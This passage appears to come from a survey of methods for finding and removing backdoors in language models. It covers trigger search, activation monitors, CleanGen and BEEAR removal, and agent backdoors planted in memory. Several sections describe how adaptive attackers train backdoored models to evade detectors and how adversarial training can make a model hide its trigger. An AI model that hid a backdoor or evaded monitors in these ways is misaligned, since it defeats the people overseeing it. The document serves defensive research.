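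The tests included reasoning models but no reasoning backdoors. For these models, the scanner calculated its score from the text after the reasoning trace, because the traces were repetitive and uninformative. It would probably miss a backdoor that made a model waste thousands of tokens on reasoning and then answer correctly.

### BadLLM-TG asks a language model to describe the pattern

*BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose triggers. The defender has the poisoned training data but doesn't know which examples the attacker altered. The suspect model is BERT, a small classifier, so there are only a few possible payloads.

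The defender first identifies the attacker's label. Classifiers tend to learn poisoned examples quickly, so the defender trains one on the data, finds the 5% of examples for which its confidence varied most early in training, and takes their most common label to be the attacker's. Llama 3.3 70B then reads the examples with that label and suggests a pattern they might share. It adds the pattern to other examples, measures how far this shifts the classifier towards the attacker's label, and revises its suggestion. Finally, the defender retrains the classifier on examples that contain the pattern but have their original labels.

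The table gives the average ASR over three datasets at a poisoning rate of 20%. MuScleLoRA, the strongest alternative tested, restricts how the classifier trains and doesn't look for a trigger.

| Trigger | No defence | ONION | MuScleLoRA | BadLLM-TG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 92.8% | 11.6% | 7.0% | 14.5% |
| Fixed sentence | 99.7% | 87.5% | 48.8% | 4.9% |
| Biblical style | 85.1% | 81.5% | 19.5% | 18.7% |
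| Grammatical structure | 95.5% | 93.8% | 42.9% | 19.0% |

The simpler defences did slightly better against rare-word triggers, but BadLLM-TG did much better against sentence and grammatical triggers. Across all four triggers, it lowered the ASR from 93.3% to 14.3%. Clean accuracy fell by only about three percentage points on average, but for film reviews with the grammatical trigger it fell from 90.6% to 70.3%. The language model probably described too broad a pattern, so the retraining made the classifier worse at classifying ordinary reviews.

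The triggers in this field's newer attacks resemble style and grammar more than a fixed string. A language model that can detect biblical phrasing could presumably also detect that the altered reviews are all about sport, or that they switch from Chinese to English. Zhang and colleagues didn't test either of these triggers or any reasoning backdoors. The method can't easily be applied to reasoning backdoors, because it depends on a short list of labels and a single correct label for each example.

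Most people who download a model don't have its training data either, so BadLLM-TG suits a developer worried about a dataset better than a user worried about a model.

### Comparing the suspect with a copy that never saw the trigger

Haselhorst and colleagues look for the part of the input space where a model behaves strangely. They start with a public model that they assume is clean, called the anchor, and train it to reproduce the suspect's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the anchor learns to imitate everything except the backdoor. They then compare the two models on new prompts. If h_l(x) is a model's internal vector at layer l, the score is

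s(x) = Σ (1 − cos(h_l^anchor(x), h_l^suspect(x)))

The sum is over the layers, and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way. A high score means the suspect is doing something the anchor didn't learn.

The score is also high for prompts that are close to the trigger in meaning. One backdoor made the model quote Voldemort when a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average group, and prompts about an obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7 above it. Neither group activates the backdoor, but an auditor who saw both near the top of the list would have a good idea of which prompts to try next.

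The table shows how well the method ranked the groups related to each hidden behaviour. The ranking score is 1 if the most relevant groups come first and 0 if none reaches the top ten. A random order would score about 0.01–0.02.

| Suspect | When the hidden behaviour appears | Ranking score, top ten groups |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | The user is obsessed with Harry Potter | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | The user reveals emotional vulnerability | 0.62 |
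| Qwen2.5 7B | The user claims a federal job and asks for a policy position | 0.32 |
| Downloaded sleeper agent | A fixed word appears | 0.34 |
| Downloaded jailbreak backdoor | Lines from *Romeo and Juliet* surround the prompt | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2, trained to underperform | A password is missing | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek 7B, possible censorship | The subject is politically sensitive in China | 0.00 |

These results are impressive for a method that is given neither the trigger nor the payload, though the test was somewhat favourable. A language model generated most of the 518 groups without information about the backdoors, but Haselhorst and colleagues specified a few close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection of prompts would contain something similar, which is plausible for Harry Potter but less so for an obscure subject. An auditor who examined the top 5% would also have to read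 roughly 26 groups, most of them harmless.

The method can't find a meaningless password or string by looking at nearby prompts, because no prompt is close to it in meaning. But the method may still reveal the payload's subject, such as harmful requests that the model would normally refuse.

Haselhorst and colleagues also simulated an attacker who trains the suspect model to look normal to this check. At the strongest setting, the backdoor worked just 13% of the time and the Harry Potter group fell to 86th place. At a milder setting, the backdoor still worked 48% of the time and the group ranked 31st, so an auditor reading the top ten would miss it. A 48% success rate would be enough for an attacker with many payloads, so their conclusion that the attacker can't hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor is only partly right. The test covered only the Harry Potter backdoor.

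This is the only one of the new search methods whose developers tested it on triggers based on subject matter. They didn't test language triggers, which might cause two problems. If the trigger is a common language such as German, the ordinary prompts may include German, and the anchor would then learn the backdoor too. If the trigger is a rare language, two independently trained models may differ on it anyway, causing false alarms. Haselhorst and colleagues also didn't test reasoning models, and all their suspects had 7 to 9 billion parameters. They measure the suspect just before it starts to respond, so the check could miss a backdoor like DarkMind's, whose trigger appears only in the model's reasoning.

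### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar's method doesn't run the suspect model at all. The defender needs the suspect's weights, the base model it came from and a few clean fine-tuned versions of that base model. Subtracting a clean version's weights from the suspect's leaves a difference ΔW for each matrix. If fine-tuning taught the suspect to watch for a particular word, the early layers should have changed in a way that affects that word more than others. For each token k, with x(k) as its usual internal vector at that layer, the method calculates

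σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW x(k)‖

over the matrices that first process the token.

This raw score is nearly useless by itself, because fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens whatever the data. Two unrelated clean models gave token scores with a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token's score with its mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) across pairs of clean models:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

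Suppose a common word scores 9.0 in the suspect model and averages 8.9 in clean models, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Its z-score is 0.25. If "ledger" scores 3.0 in the suspect model and averages 2.0 in clean models, with a standard deviation of 0.1, its z-score is 10. Ranking by z-score therefore puts "ledger" first, even though the common word has the higher raw score.

Khilar trained small models to answer questions about capital cities. The backdoored models agreed with a user's wrong suggestion when a two-word phrase came first. The training data also included similar phrases with no effect, so the method couldn't succeed just by detecting that some phrase was special. Khilar counted a result as a success only if the top-ranked token in the entire vocabulary was part of the trigger.

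| Attacker | Backdoors with a trigger token in first place |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, SmolLM2 360M | 8 of 8 |
| Ordinary, GPT-2-medium | 6 of 6 |
| Knows the method and designs the backdoor around it | 0 of 16 |

The 14 successes are strong evidence for this narrow setting, since Khilar fixed the calculation before creating the triggers. Six more backdoors in Qwen2.5-0.5B gave the same result, but Khilar doesn't count them because that model had learned the task poorly.

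Attackers who adapt to the search method are a serious problem. Only four of the 16 backdoored models lost their backdoor when adapted to evade the search, so the attacker often gave up nothing. A different adaptive attack also reduced trigger recovery to zero in a test of two trigger designs, with no loss of attack success or clean accuracy. Khilar concludes that the method can't be relied on against an attacker who knows what it calculates. It could still catch one who copied an older attack.

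The method can also detect whether a model has a backdoor without identifying the trigger. In one test it wrongly flagged two of six clean models because they had been trained with a different learning rate. After Khilar corrected for the overall size of the weight changes, the method flagged none of the six and still detected every backdoor in that test.

The experiments only cover models of up to about half a billion parameters, and other work that Khilar cites gives reason to doubt that weight-based methods scale to larger models. One detector perfectly separated poisoned adapters from clean ones in models of 1.5 billion parameters (a score of 1.00, where 0.5 is chance), but scored only 0.65 at 7 billion.

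Khilar didn't test topic, language or reasoning backdoors. The method ranks single tokens and excludes very short ones, so it suits rare words best. A topic spreads its effect over many words, and the order of languages in a text isn't a property of any one token.

### Can one activation detector catch every backdoor?

The methods above search a model before anyone uses it. Another option is to monitor its internal activations while it runs. This doesn't require guessing the trigger, because the monitor only needs to detect unusual activity when the trigger arrives.

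In the best-known example, Anthropic researchers trained linear probes on the *Sleeper Agents* models in 2024, using generic pairs of contrasting statements rather than triggered prompts. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) cites an AUROC above 99%, meaning that the probes almost always scored a random triggered prompt as more suspicious than a random normal one. But Anthropic had planted those backdoors itself, and they all involved an obvious switch to bad behaviour. A model that recommends a particular VPN or multiplies by 2.1 may not internally represent this as wrong.

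*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that when a trigger made a model comply with a harmful request, the model's internal representation of that request moved towards those of harmless requests. A detector that looked for signs of harm would therefore detect fewer of them when the backdoor was active. The hidden French signal in the *Gaperon* models poses a similar problem for a monitor that looks for French.

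A detector can do better if it has examples of the trigger. Antoun and colleagues identified the *Gaperon* triggers almost perfectly. They found separate features for detecting the trigger, carrying the signal through the model and later tracking the language. They think this division of roles is the finding most likely to apply to other backdoors, but they tested only language switching. Another method that Khilar cites, *Watch the Weights*, flagged 56–100% of triggered prompts with at most 1% false alarms, but according to the paper, it can detect only behaviours that appear in its calibration data.

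Activation matching has the broadest evidence. Haselhorst and colleagues applied the same procedure to backdoors, deliberate underperformance, cheating on coding tests and censorship, with results ranging from excellent to useless. No study has run a single detector with fixed settings on word, topic, language and reasoning backdoors, so there is little evidence that one would work on all of them.

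### Removing a backdoor without finding it

He et al. tested three defences on the BLOOM model that they had poisoned with TUBA in Spanish and Indonesian. The payload was the fixed hateful sentence, and the attack success rate (ASR) is an average across languages.

| Defence | Average ASR |
|---|---|
| None | 61.6% |
| Further fine-tuning on clean data | 53.9% |
| BEEAR | 54.7% |
| CleanGen | 0.0% |

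Clean fine-tuning barely helped, presumably because the model doesn't unlearn its response to a trigger that never appears in the clean data. Clean fine-tuning helped even less against *Thought-Transfer*.

BEEAR looks for a change to the model's internal activations that produces bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite that change, so it doesn't need the trigger's wording. It relies on this change being similar to the one the real trigger causes, which may not have been true across BLOOM's languages.

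CleanGen works while the model is writing. It compares the probability that the suspect gives to each token with the probability from a reference model:

ratio = P_suspect(token) / P_reference(token)

If the suspect model gives the first word of the hateful sentence a probability of 0.9 and the reference model gives it 0.001, the ratio is 900, and CleanGen uses the reference model's word instead. CleanGen suppresses the payload but leaves the backdoor in the weights, so the protection ends when somebody runs the model without CleanGen.

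The 0.0% result is the best in this section, but it depends on having a reference model without the same backdoor. A defender who has one could use it instead of the suspect model, unless the suspect is better at the task. The reference also has to be competent in the user's language, or CleanGen may reject good text. Two models that learned from the same poisoned web pages might give the payload similar probabilities, and the ratio would be close to 1.

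A hateful sentence is also an easy payload for CleanGen to catch because a normal model would almost never write it. Padding in a reasoning trace could be harder to stop because, once a fluent but useless passage has begun, the reference model may also assign each next word a high probability. These tests covered cross-lingual transfer, but not reasoning backdoors or triggers that consist of a whole language.

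Khilar's experiments suggest that finding even part of the trigger makes removal easier. A small change to the weights based on the recovered token removed the backdoor, while every alternative Khilar tried failed. Restoring all the weights the search had examined left the attack success rate at 97%, so the traces that reveal a trigger may lie outside the part of the model that makes the trigger work. Critical-CoT instead trains the model to ignore odd phrases, but this also depends on the trigger looking odd.

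Trying to remove a backdoor can make matters worse by hiding it. Hubinger and colleagues found that adversarial training, which deliberately provokes bad behaviour and trains against it, could teach a backdoored model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it passed more tests with the backdoor intact.

### Agents have more places to search

An agent is a language model with tools, such as email or a command line, and often a memory that lasts between tasks. Matsuoka's analysis, from August 2026, treats a trigger as a condition on the whole system:

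T(x, e, m, h) = 1

Here x is the user's input, e is outside material such as web pages and tool descriptions, m is the agent's memory, and h is the software that runs the model and gives it permissions. The condition can depend on the user's language or location, the name of a connected tool, or something that builds up over several turns. A test in an ordinary chat window might never satisfy it, even if the tester used the right words.

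A trigger based on location is particularly hard for the search methods to find. An agent may get its location from a calendar or a server setting, and a scanner that only puts phrases before prompts would never change either one. Language is easier to vary, but a tester would have to repeat the agent's tasks in each language, with the same tools and permissions as in real use.

An attacker can also plant a backdoor outside the model, by putting a conditional rule in an agent's memory, in the documents it retrieves or in an add-on. A scan of the weights would not find this rule, and removing it is harder too. Replacing the model leaves the poisoned memory in place, and deleting the email that contained the trigger leaves the rule, which another such email could activate. If the agent can write to its own backups, restoring them may bring the rule back. Matsuoka therefore recommends limits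 that don't depend on detection, such as separate approval for destructive actions and backups that the agent can't alter.

Matsuoka analyzed possible attacks without running an experiment, so the analysis doesn't measure how often language and location triggers work in agents or whether any search finds them. Matsuoka also found no public report of an attack that combined all the stages. None of the search methods above was tested on an agent.

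### Which backdoors the methods were tested on

| Method | What the defender needs | Topic triggers | Language triggers or cross-lingual transfer | Reasoning backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Weights and a test for the payload | Not by its developers; sampling leaked little from a Harry Potter backdoor | Not tested | Not tested, though some models were reasoning models |
| BadLLM-TG | The poisoned training data and a short list of labels | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
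| Activation matching | Weights and a clean anchor model | Tested; good on some planted backdoors, weak on censorship | Not tested | Not tested |
| Weights-only recovery | Weights, the base model and clean fine-tuned versions | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | Weights and, for reliable detection, triggered examples | Not tested | Only with a change of language as the payload | Not tested |
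| Clean fine-tuning | Weights and clean data | Failed on *Thought-Transfer* | Small effect on TUBA | Failed on *Thought-Transfer* |
| BEEAR | Weights and examples of good and bad behaviour | Not in these tests | Small effect on TUBA | Not in these tests |
| CleanGen | Token probabilities and a trustworthy reference model | Not in these tests | Stopped TUBA's hateful sentence | Not in these tests |
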